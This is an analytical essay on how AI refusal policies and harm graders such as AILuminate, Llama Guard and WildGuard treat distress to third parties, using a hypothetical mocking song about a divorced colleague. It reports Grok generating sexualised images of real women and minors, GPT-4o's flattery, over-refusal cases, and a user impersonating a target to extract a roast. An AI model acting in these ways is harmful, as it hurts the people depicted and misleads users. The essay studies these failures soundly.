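In the third experiment, one participant was left out of the game while another watched, and both rated how much it had hurt the player. Observers who thought they were on a different team from the player gave lower ratings than the players did, while the ratings of those who thought they were on the same team did not differ significantly from the players'. All the observers had watched the same kind of game, so a lack of information about what had happened cannot explain the gap. *Changing Places*, a review chapter on such gaps,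 opens with Adam Smith's view that we can form an idea of another person's feelings only by imagining our own in their situation. An observer who does not identify with the player may imagine less hurt than the player felt.

The fourth experiment found a similar gap within the same person. A week after being left out, people remembered their mood as better than they had rated it at the time. A witness who describes their distress to a court months later may therefore understate it, although a witness with a stake in the case also has a reason to exaggerate. The speech recordings that El-Tawil and colleagues used partly fit this pattern. Speakers who rated their emotions after watching themselves on video agreed with observers much more closely than speakers who rated them straight after talking, but only the first group had been acting.

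In the last experiment, middle-school teachers played Cyberball and then read about a boy called Roger who bullied a girl called Anna. Teachers who had been left out of the game thought Anna had suffered more, and they recommended harsher punishment for Roger and more support for Anna. The experiment shows that a recent experience can change how people judge someone else's suffering, but it doesn't show which teachers were right, because there was no rating from Anna herself.

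These experiments seem to have no published direct replication, but a later study partly supports them. UChicago News' *Bystanders may be more likely to punish bullies than help victims* reports that people who were upset with someone for giving harsh feedback punished that person with a louder blast of sound, especially if they had been bullied themselves. Feeling sorry for the victim made no difference. The study supports the idea that past experience affects outsiders' responses, but it does not confirm that outsiders underestimate suffering, because it measured punishment rather than estimates of pain.

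### Why outsiders err in both directions

Outsiders flagged far too much in the Instagram study and far too little in the TalkLife study, partly because their instructions differed. Park and colleagues' assistants could flag anything that might make someone uncomfortable, while Kim and colleagues' undergraduates agreed to answer "no" when unsure. Researchers can shift annotators between flagging too much and flagging too little by rewording the question.

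Changing the wording would not have made Park and colleagues' assistants accurate, however, because their precision and recall were both low. A stricter rule would have removed many of the friends' jokes from their list, but it would not have added the selfies. The assistants made both kinds of error because they judged content by how it looked. Content can look worse than it is, as when two friends enjoy trading crude jokes, or better than it is, as when someone sends a polite message after the recipient has asked them to stop. Bejar's finding about benign-looking content at Facebook fits the second pattern.

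The relationship between sender and recipient also affects labels in more than one way. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that young people were less likely to see a remark as toxic if it came from a friend than from a stranger. That comparison is shaky, because the harmless remarks all came from public datasets and the researchers treated them as coming from strangers. But among the remarks that seemed toxic, the young people rated those from family members as more dangerous. A model that applied a looser standard to remarks from relatives would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

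The direction of the error also varies with the group that a message targets. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. Developers therefore cannot correct outsiders' labels by shifting every score in the same direction.

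A better remedy is to ask the person concerned. *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (2026) describes MOSafely, a dashboard where young people upload their private messages, check the risks an AI system has identified, and correct its labels. They can also correct its guess about their relationship with the sender and add other context. The dashboard might have caught the thirteen selfies, but only after the participant had received them.

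Nobody can do the same for the divorce song before it exists, but the user can supply some of the context that Park and colleagues' assistants overlooked. The user might mention that the colleague jokes about the divorce every day, or that the colleague walked out the last time someone else joked about it.

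## What AI refusal policies use in place of distress

A developer's written rules partly determine whether its chatbot gives such details any weight. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the model should respond.

Developers train models to refuse requests that break their rules for customers. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), they often remove material related to such requests from the training data. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later ones. Meta's report on Llama 2 listed the risks the company wanted this training to reduce, including terrorism, theft, defamation and eating disorders. A model can often recognise such subjects from the request,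 without having to predict how anyone will feel.

### Wording on cruelty and real people

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is broadly meant to prevent "real-world harm". An archived version of Anthropic's rules prohibits using the model to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals". "Humiliate" is the closest of these words to a distress standard, but it is ambiguous, since it can mean making someone feel small or degrading them in front of others whether or not they mind. The archived version also bans products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm". That rule names the harm, but it applies based on the intent of the people behind the product, whether or not anyone suffers.

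In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to engage in "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly instructs them to and no other principle forbids it. Stricter rules cover insults about race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability, and requests for private information about people. None of these rules requires the model to estimate how upset the person would be.

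OpenAI published a revised and reorganised edition of the document in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar overall to the previous edition, with the absolute limits unchanged. OpenAI had removed language about kindness and loving humanity, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz thought this a mistake. The new edition does ask for care for the circumstances of those affected, as Newsroom America reported, and these include the colleague's divorce and presumably the colleague's feelings about it.

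OpenAI has separate rules for its customers. A copy of its *Usage policies* from October 2025 prohibits some uses of a person's likeness without consent, and the distribution of private or sensitive information without authorisation. These rules depend on consent, like the laws on intimate images. They would apply if the user wanted the song sung in a clone of the colleague's voice, or wanted a verse to include the colleague's medical history.

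The current rules for Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, are in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which used to carry xAI's name. Users may not defame people, stalk them, publish their private details or portray them "in a false light". The policy also includes the instruction to "be a good human", but does not mention harassment, humiliation or distress.

The table sorts these rules by the proxy they use.

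| Proxy | Example | What it can miss in the divorce song |
|---|---|---|
| Content category | OpenAI's ban on demeaning protected groups | Cruel lines about the divorce itself |
| Intention | Anthropic's rule on deceptive products | A friendly song that devastates the colleague |
| Status of the person | OpenAI's privacy rule, which protects public figures less | How fragile this particular colleague is |
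| Consent | OpenAI's rule on likenesses | Lyrics that use no photograph or voice |
| Likely severity | Anthropic's guidance that Claude should weigh how probable and how severe a harm is | Anything the user leaves out |
| Complaint afterwards | Report buttons and forms | Everything that happened before the complaint |

### How each company's rules apply to the song

The 2025 Model Spec illustrates its rule on abuse with short examples. In one, a user says they hate a coworker who types slowly. OpenAI wants the model to sympathise with the user, and counts a sarcastic remark about the coworker as a violation. In another, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him. OpenAI wants the model to make the jokes, and counts a refusal as a violation.

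The divorce song falls between these examples. The user has explicitly asked for mockery, as the professor did, but the target is someone other than the user, as in the slow typist example. Read literally, the rule lets the model write the song, because the user gave an explicit instruction and divorce is not a protected characteristic.

In a third example, a user who likes to taunt a child at school for being gay has run out of ideas. The model should decline and offer jokes that put nobody down. The user admits to bullying, but the model's stated reason for declining is that the taunts concern the child's identity. If the taunts were about the divorce of the child's parents, the rule on protected groups would not apply, although the child might be just as miserable. OpenAI would surely not want its model to help with those taunts either, but the rule on abuse does not clearly forbid it.

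The same edition has one example about exploiting a named person's feelings. A user wants a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour called John to turn him against the mayor, and OpenAI wants the model to refuse. The example belongs to a rule about political manipulation, so it would not cover a song that played on the same insecurities to make John's neighbours laugh.

OpenAI ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule, such as the ban on hateful content. The rule on abuse is at user level, and Mowshowitz notes that users can still explicitly override such principles in the new edition. A user who wants a song about a colleague can therefore lift the rule that protects the colleague. Under Meta's self-report requirement, by contrast, the affected person decides whether some kinds of insult stay up.

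OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this ranking by saying that the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason to let users write satire or argue for unpopular opinions, but a weaker one in the colleague's case, because the colleague's autonomy is also at stake and the colleague cannot give the model instructions.

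Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude instead weighs how likely the song is to hurt someone and how badly. Anthropic does not give a formula, but a simple one illustrates the weighing. Let p be the chance that the song would seriously distress the colleague, H the harm if it did, and V the value of the song if the colleague would enjoy it. Refusing is better when p × H > (1 − p) × V, or p > V ÷ (V + H). If the distress would be three times as bad as the song would be good, the model should refuse once p exceeds 1/4.

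Estimating p is hard because the model has no record of how colleagues reacted to songs in earlier cases, and the user supplies all the facts about this one. Two careful people could put p at 10% and 40% for the same request, and would reach opposite decisions.

The SpaceXSI policy probably allows the song if it is true. A verse that invents an affair could be defamatory, and one that reveals a secret might invade the colleague's privacy. A verse about the colleague spending their birthday alone in a hotel would break none of the listed rules if everyone at work already knew.

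### Asking, softening or declining

The new Model Spec tells OpenAI's models to seek clarification when they need it or to offer a safer alternative, so a model has options besides writing the song or refusing. It also discusses a user who is about to send an angry email. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that such a user might regret sending it "on reflection", and that the model can raise this but should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

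The passage concerns the sender's regret, so the recipient's feelings matter only if the sender would later care about them. A model following it could tell the user that jokes about divorce sometimes hurt people going through one, then write the song if the user still wanted it. The warning would help a user who hadn't considered this, but it wouldn't stop someone who intended to cause hurt.

A question about the colleague would be more useful than a general warning. The model might ask whether the colleague knows about the song, or whether they joke about the divorce themselves. Suppose that 20% of colleagues in such cases would be seriously distressed. Suppose too that users say "they'll love it" in 95% of the cases where the colleague would enjoy the song, and in 80% of the cases where the colleague would be hurt, because some users lie and others misjudge. These figures are invented,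 but they show how much the answer can tell the model:

- If the user says the colleague will love it, the chance of serious distress falls from 20% to about 17%.
- If the user says anything else, it rises to 50%.

With the threshold of 1/4 from the earlier example, the model should write the song without asking or after a confident answer, but decline after a hesitant one. The question is therefore worth asking mainly because some users will admit that the colleague would hate the song.

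How much softening the lyrics helps also depends on the colleague. If the colleague jokes about the divorce but is sensitive about their children, the model can leave the children out. If the colleague has begged the office never to mention the divorce, a gentle song about it may hurt almost as much as a cruel one, and the model should suggest another subject. The user loses little if the model declines to write a song for a party, but more if the song is satire of a politician.

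### Why the model cannot check consent

The user may answer that the colleague asked for the song. The model cannot check with the colleague, and a screenshot of a friendly message could be fake or come from an unrelated conversation. Asking for more detail would catch some careless liars, but an honest user with a poor memory might also be unable to provide it.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec includes an example in which a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate he is thinking of voting for. OpenAI wants the model to give general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule against targeted political manipulation "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

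A user could use the same trick to get a roast of someone else, by writing "I'm getting divorced, roast me", adding details from the colleague's life, and playing the result at the party. Yet OpenAI wants its models to roast the professor on his word alone. The difference is defensible, since most people who ask for jokes about themselves are probably telling the truth, and an insult about baldness does limited damage if they are lying. The case for trusting the user weakens as the details become more personal, and is weakest when the request includes a full name.

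Under another rule in that edition, the model should generally agree to translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user supplies, and should assume that the user has "the rights and permissions to provide the content". OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so a corrected copy adds little risk. This is persuasive for spelling corrections, but less so for changes that make harmful text more effective. If a user asks the model to improve a clumsy, cruel song, a version that scans well is more likely to get a laugh and be remembered. The rule does not allow the model to add new forbidden material, but the model could still improve the rhymes.

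### Grok and photographs of real people

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, a January 2026 paper on AI companies' contracts, explains that users gave Grok a woman's photograph and told it to undress her without her consent. Grok sometimes produced a picture of her in a small bikini instead.

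The applicable rules appear to have been those in xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which took effect in January 2025. It prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualising or exploiting children, and violating a person's privacy or right to publicity. It did not mention consent or undressing people.

Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews technology for families, traced Grok's role in nonconsensual deepfakes to the summer of 2025. The practice grew quickly after Musk promoted the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini. Belanger (2026), in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, reports estimates that the images harmed perhaps millions of people in the days that followed. These estimates do not measure distress, since many of the people pictured may never have seen the images, and others may have been more angry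 than upset.

Musk had chosen to post his own picture and the women had not agreed to theirs, but someone could have typed much the same instruction in both cases.

On 2 January the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content without people's consent, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Grok had also published images of minors in minimal clothing, in apparent violation of xAI's policy, and some of these were later taken down. On 3 January X's safety team blamed the users who had written the prompts. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (Belanger, 2026) reports that X planned to remove those users and announced no change to Grok. Journalists who asked xAI for comment got the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies", according to Wikipedia's article *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*.

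The company then changed the product in two steps. By 9 January, users on X were getting a message that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images with Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that people could still generate images in the separate Grok app without paying. Charging for the feature probably reduced the number of images, but a user's payment does not show that the woman in the photograph agreed.

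On 14 January xAI announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the change covered all X users, including subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) described a narrower restriction, which blocked generating images of undressed people only where such images were illegal. It also reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating whether the images broke state law.

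The French accusation and the Californian investigation both concerned images made or posted without the subject's consent. As reported, neither depended on showing how any of the women felt.

SpaceXSI's written policy (August 2026 version) now prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons", along with any alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. The company may have added the clause earlier, because *Provision record*, an entry on the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, dates the site's first capture of it to 12 July.

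### Which proxy failed

For adults, the 2025 policy relied on a content category that was too narrow. If someone alters a photograph of a woman in a coat to show her in a bikini, the result is not obviously pornographic, and a moderator who hasn't seen the original might think it harmless. The picture is objectionable because of how it was made and because she never agreed to it, and neither fact is visible in the finished image.

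The policy prohibited sexualising children, but Grok produced sexualised images of them anyway, so the failure was in enforcement rather than wording. On the day of the final restriction, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*. Even if that was true, it did not answer the complaint, because a picture can sexualise a child who is not naked.

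The block on edits replaced "pornographic" with a category that a model can apply more easily: revealing clothing on a real person. Applying it does not require anyone to establish consent or predict distress. The block will sometimes stop a harmless edit, such as a swimwear designer trying out a new pattern on a photograph of a willing model. That seems a minor drawback, since the designer has other ways to do the work and the women in the photographs had no way to prevent the edits.

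The same solution would not work for the divorce song. Developers can stop a model from putting real people in bikinis without losing much of value, but a ban on unflattering words about real people would rule out satire, complaints about landlords and honest references. The Grok case is good evidence for simple category rules on sexual images, but it is little help in deciding how to handle insults.

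### Complaints from people who are not users

The people in the photographs could object afterwards. Under both the 2025 and 2026 policies, people can report content through a menu in Grok or by email. Someone without access to Grok can only use email. Neither policy sets a deadline for a reply or explains what a complainant must show.

Some women asked Grok itself to delete the pictures. Belanger warned that this might force them to bring any lawsuit in a court of Musk's choosing. The company's policies treat anyone who uses the service as having agreed to its rules, so a woman who never wanted to use Grok might accept those rules by asking it to delete a picture. A court might refuse to hold her to them, but she would first have to pay a lawyer to argue the point.

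She could see the images because Grok posted many of them publicly on X. But the colleague at the party who hears a song may not know that a chatbot wrote it, let alone which one. OpenAI provides a form for reporting content, but a complaint that "one of your users had a song written about me" gives the company little to search for. Even a detailed complaint may not lead to action. The woman suing OpenAI in California says the company called her notice serious and then left her former partner's account alone.

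Companies also learn less from outsiders than from customers. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes that year's revision to user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities. The list does not include the people Claude's users write about, though they could influence the policy through regulators.

Organised groups on social media have used complaint systems against the people those systems should protect. Anthropic's rules for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, prohibit using an agent to report people in bulk or to coordinate harassment campaigns across several accounts. They also ban impersonating anyone, private or public, without their consent.

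### Written rules and actual refusals

These documents are good evidence of how companies want their models to behave, but much weaker evidence of how the models actually behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) defines a model spec as a description of how a developer intends its models to behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

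*SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own documents, points to significant gaps between the two. It gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to the Model Spec. A model with that flaw will readily accept that the colleague is going to love the song, even if the written rules require it to ask.

An AI model's behaviour can fall far short of a written rule, as Grok's did. In January 2026, Common Sense Media assessed Grok and found biased responses, sexually violent language and poor handling of "edgy" or "offensive" requests, even in the mode meant for children. Grok itself wrote these replies, whereas xAI, in its policy at the time, asked users not to harm people.

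Models can also refuse too much. In its 2025 examples, OpenAI counts it as a mistake for a model to refuse to roast a professor who asks for it, criticise "conversion therapy" for gay and transgender people, give out a mayor's office number, or write an advertisement for a flatmate that excludes parents. A tester could check whether a model gets these right, because the correct answer is clear from the request. The professor is asking about himself, the therapy is a practice rather than a person, and the mayor's office number is public.

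Over-refusal is much harder to measure when the request is about a private individual. Suppose a tester collects 100 requests for songs about colleagues. In 50 cases the colleague would be delighted by the song, and in the other 50 the colleague would be distraught, but the two sets of requests are worded identically. A model that writes every song makes 50 mistakes, as does a model that refuses every song, and a model that chooses at random makes about 50. The tester would learn how willing each model was to write such songs, but not which had the better judgement.

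The tester could add a sentence to each request, such as "she sings about it herself every Friday" or "he cried the last time someone brought it up". A good model should then fulfil most requests with the first kind of sentence and decline most with the second. This would test whether the model uses what the user says about the colleague, which is fair to expect of a refusal policy, but not how it handles requests from the many users who leave that information out.

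## What automated harm graders measure

Companies rely on harm graders because people can't read every chatbot answer. A grader might have to assess the divorce song.

### How developers build a grader

Developers usually build a grader in four steps:

1. They write a hazard list, which names and defines the kinds of content the grader should catch.
2. They collect examples that people or other models have labelled, or write a rubric, a set of scoring instructions.
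3. They train a model on the examples, or give a general-purpose model the rubric, so that it outputs a label or a score.
4. They choose a cut-off, the score above which content counts as harmful.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has twelve hazard categories, and its safety test covers English, French and Chinese. For version 1.0, described in *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons bought 24,000 English prompts from three suppliers. Two contracted companies then labelled a sample of chatbots' answers. Three raters judged whether each answer violated the written standard, and the majority decided. MLCommons used these labels to fine-tune several models, which now grade answers jointly. It keeps the exact combination of models secret because a developer who had it could filter a chatbot's answers to get a perfect grade.

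The output of Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta, begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that a developer can use the probability behind that first word as a score and set a cut-off. If the divorce song scores 0.4, a cut-off of 0.3 blocks it and a cut-off of 0.5 lets it through.

AILuminate's designers adjust their cut-offs using entropy, a measure of how unsure a model is. For a model that gives probability p to each possible label, entropy is H = −Σ p log p. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when the model is split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", and 0.20 when it gives one of them 95%. A label with low entropy is more likely to be correct, but entropy does not measure how bad the harm would be. For example, a grader could be 95% sure that a feeble ethnic joke breaks the rule on hate, and undecided about a song that would leave the colleague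 unable to work.

Choosing a cut-off means trading missed violations against wrongly flagged acceptable answers. AILuminate's designers wanted to miss as few violations as possible, so their grader wrongly flags many acceptable answers. On Meta's own English test set, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones, according to Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card. If 10 of every 1,000 answers were unsafe, a filter with those rates would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 109 safe ones.

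### Distress in the hazard lists

None of AILuminate's twelve categories is about distress. "Psychological abuse" appears once, alongside threats and intimidation, as an example of a nonviolent crime that a chatbot must not enable, encourage or endorse. Sexual harassment comes under sex-related crimes. The hate category prohibits demeaning people for their "sensitive personal characteristics" but not for other reasons, such as their profession or political affiliation, so it allows a song that calls a colleague a useless accountant.

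The list does not mention divorce. An annotator could mark the song as a violation by deciding that it helps the user commit psychological abuse, but two of the instructions weigh against this. Under the first, annotators tend to treat truly ambiguous content as benign. The second allows characters in a story to say things that the chatbot may not say in its own voice, and it could cover a comic song.

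The consortium defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as a combination of the harm's probability and severity. *AILuminate* states that the hazard list "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". The grader therefore does not measure probability or severity, both of which Anthropic asks Claude to weigh.

Meta aligned Llama Guard 4 with the MLCommons list. The model card keeps threats and intimidation as examples of nonviolent crime but does not mention psychological abuse. Its hate category includes race, disability, sex and serious disease among its protected characteristics, but not marital status. Meta has published two versions of the privacy category. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it covers any "sensitive, personal information about private individuals", which would include a verse about the colleague's treatment for alcoholism. The model card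 limits it to information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security, which probably excludes the verse.

A developer using Llama Guard can replace Meta's harm categories, and could add one for messages likely to cause a private person serious distress. The model reads the user's request along with the chatbot's answer, so a remark in the request that a colleague hates jokes about their divorce could change its classification. Without such a remark, adding the category gives the model no more evidence of how the colleague would react.

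*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a grader with 13 categories of risk, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Most of its 86,759 training items are synthetic (written by language models). The researchers used GPT-4 to check the labels on the synthetic answers and had people check 500 of GPT-4's labels. GPT-4's labels matched the human majority on 92% of requests and 82% of answers. The labels for requests that real users had typed to chatbots came from OpenAI's moderation tool, so WildGuard was trained partly on another grader's labels.

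Three annotators labelled each of the 1,725 pairs of requests and answers in the test set, and the majority label was treated as correct. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 on whether the request was harmful, 0.50 on whether the answer was harmful, and 0.72 on whether the model had refused. They may have agreed more often about refusals because a refusal is visible in the text.

| Grader | Categories closest to a cruel message | Who supplied the labels |
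|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | Hate, sexual harassment, and psychological abuse as a crime | Raters at two contracted companies |
| Llama Guard 4 | Hate, sexual harassment, and threats and intimidation as crimes | Data from earlier Llama Guard models, plus new data partly written by expert annotators |
| WildGuard | Harmful language | GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation tool, earlier datasets, and three annotators per test item |

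The published accounts of these graders do not mention any labels from affected people. Much of WildGuard's data involved no real person to ask, because a language model had invented the situations. Researchers studying teenagers' Instagram messages could at least ask the recipients.

### Rubrics that define harm differently

Developers who use a rubric must define "harmful", and their definitions differ. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares several rubrics. In one, the grader looks for unethical, racist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. In another, the grader rates an answer from 1 to 10 on how fully it completes a forbidden task, taking account of its clarity and detail. In a third, the grader can count an answer as unsafe only if the request was harmful and the answer gives specific details.

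The third rubric makes sense for weapons, where a vague answer gives an attacker little help, but it works badly for insults. If the user asked for an ordinary birthday song and the chatbot added a vicious verse about the divorce, the grader would have to rate the song as safe.

Yang and colleagues propose that a harmful answer must be unsafe, relevant to the request, and useful to the person who made it. To test existing graders, they collected more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and answers. For each harmful prompt, they prepared four harmful answers and eight that failed at least one of the three conditions. A grader received credit for scoring the harmful answers higher. The best of nearly 20 existing methods scored 0.823 out of 1. Two older methods, ROUGE and METEOR, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text, did better than language models used as judges. The models tended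 to overrate answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful.

ROUGE and METEOR compared each response with a harmful reference answer, which a live filter would not have. The usefulness condition also assumes that the user causes the harm by acting on the answer. But a song with clumsy rhymes and no good jokes might be useless to the user and still humiliate the colleague.

### One hundred people rate 150 prompts

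In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied how much people disagree about harm. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test and had a language model write eleven versions of each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of these versions, most of them borderline, and had 100 people in the United States rate each one, giving 15,000 ratings.

The raters imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate response to each prompt, and rated its potential harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. For prompts in between, they relied on their own values. They judged harmfulness in general and were not asked how distressed they felt, nor were they the people whom the prompts might harm.

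Other models estimated which kinds of harm each prompt involved. Prompts with more potential for child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those with more potential for psychological or social harm got lower ones. Together, the features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variance in the ratings.

The result for psychological harm is easy to overstate, because it comes from a regression that estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant, and the raters never scored psychological harm itself. The prompts involving it may simply have been milder. But a grader trained on these ratings might give little weight to cruelty unless there is also a physical danger or a crime.

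People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, as did people who used social media more often. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. These traits explained only 2.3% of the variance on their own, and 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. The researchers note that the share had to be small because most of the variation was between prompts. Still, knowing a rater's background would help little in predicting how that rater scored a particular prompt.

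The study had no independent measure of harm, so it could not show whose ratings were closer to the truth. The link with online toxicity might suggest that people who have been harassed notice harm that others miss, much as teachers who had just been left out of a game thought a bullied girl had suffered more. But the ratings also covered subjects such as fraud and hacking.

Li, Mire and colleagues then tested how well AI models could predict the ratings. They used mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and rating, regardless of direction. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, predictions p and ratings r:

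MAE = (|p₁ − r₁| + … + |pₙ − rₙ|) ÷ n

If a model predicts 0.2 and 0.7 for two prompts that a rater scored 0.5 and 0.6, the errors are 0.3 and 0.1, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.2. A lower MAE is better. The table gives results for 50 prompts set aside for testing.

| Method | What it had besides the prompt | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, yes-or-no label | Nothing | 0.403 |
| Random baseline | Nothing | 0.386 |
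| WildGuard, probability | Nothing | 0.364 |
| GPT-4.1 | Nothing | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 | Average ratings of 100 other prompts | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | A summary of the person's values, inferred from their ratings | 0.233 |
| GPT-4.1 | The person's own ratings of 100 other prompts | 0.196 |

WildGuard's label did slightly worse than chance, but the comparison puts yes-or-no labels at a disadvantage. Such a label can only be 0 or 1, so it is wrong by 0.5 whenever a rater chooses the middle of the scale. If ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a yes-or-no grader that put every prompt on the correct side of the middle would have a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.25, the same as a grader that always answered 0.5. WildGuard was also designed to sort requests into two groups, and these prompts were mostly borderline. Its probabilities aren't limited to 0 and 1, but they were still only a little better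 than chance.

Giving GPT-4.1 average ratings barely improved its predictions, while giving it the person's own ratings cut the error by about a quarter. GPT-5 with the same personal ratings had almost the same error, 0.195. Even the best predictions were therefore off by nearly 20 points on the 100-point scale.

Applying this method to the divorce song would require a long list of the colleague's past ratings, which a chatbot writing for somebody else is very unlikely to have. With that list, the model could predict how harmful the colleague would consider a request, but not how much it would distress them. The colleague might rate the song at 30 because it couldn't kill anyone, and still be upset enough to cry.

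### Graders that know the user's circumstances

An automated grader can score the same answer differently when given information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. OpenAI's o3 scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles, which included details such as income, debts and illness.

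The same answers averaged about 5 ("safe") for a generic user, 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability, and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. An average over all users could therefore look fine even though the advice was risky for the most vulnerable.

In a second experiment, the users' questions included one, three or five personal facts, so the chatbots could tailor their advice. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but stayed about a point below those the grader gave without seeing the profile. The researchers selected the facts in two ways: by how relevant professionals considered them, and by how likely ordinary users said they would be to mention them. Scores did not differ significantly between the two methods, largely because they produced nearly the same list.

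Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human experts. When someone is described as ill and in debt, a grader may give almost any advice a lower score, whether the advice is good or bad. The experiments are therefore good evidence that context changes the score, but weaker evidence that the lower score is correct.

They also concern a user who asks for advice and then follows it. A tester could adapt the method to the divorce song by giving the grader the lyrics and a profile of the colleague, then checking whether the score moved in the right direction. However, the grader would not have such a profile in live use.

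### Psychiatrists who disagree

Better-qualified annotators might help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental-health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored eight aspects of each answer on five-point scales.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. A value below 0.40 counts as poor. The results ranged from 0.087, for whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, to 0.295, for how well it showed that it had listened. The psychiatrists disagreed most over answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over answers about attention-deficit disorder.

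The low correlations may somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. When most answers are of similar quality, even small differences between ratings lower the correlation. The average deviation was only about 0.6 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder.

But much of the disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for clarity about the chatbot's limits, because those answers did not expressly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave an answer a 4, the first nearly always gave it a 2, and the average of 3 was a score that neither thought it deserved.

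In interviews, one psychiatrist described first checking whether anything could hurt the user, another whether the user would go on to seek help, and the third whether the answer suited the user's culture. The third also said the risk depends on things such as how isolated the user is, and that "we don't know these things about the user". Three people cannot represent a profession, and another panel might agree more, but the study shows that expertise and joint training do not guarantee a shared standard.

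The psychiatrists disagreed partly about what makes an answer good, and there may be no fact that would settle that. The question about the song does have a factual answer, but experts could not determine it from the lyrics.

### Whether safety tests neglect emotional harm

Ifländer and colleagues argue that safety frameworks neglect emotional harm. They cite a review of 144 open safety datasets, the vast majority of which covered content that was factually dangerous, toxic, biased or a breach of privacy. The hazard lists of AILuminate and Llama Guard fit that description. But whether these frameworks neglect emotional harm depends partly on how one sorts the categories, since a dataset of hateful messages covers content that hurts people's feelings even if its designers never mention feelings.

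Ifländer and colleagues count an effect on someone's emotional life as harmful "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". For example, a person who has slowly come to depend on a flattering chatbot may sincerely report being happy with it. The researchers argue that in such cases developers cannot establish the ground truth only from what people report at the time.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents more than 800 measures of chatbot behaviour, many of them about psychological outcomes. One model plays a teenage or adult user over several turns, and another judges whether the chatbot showed a particular behaviour, such as recommending professional support or using pet names. In the psychological area, ten chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.8% of tests but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 44.6%.

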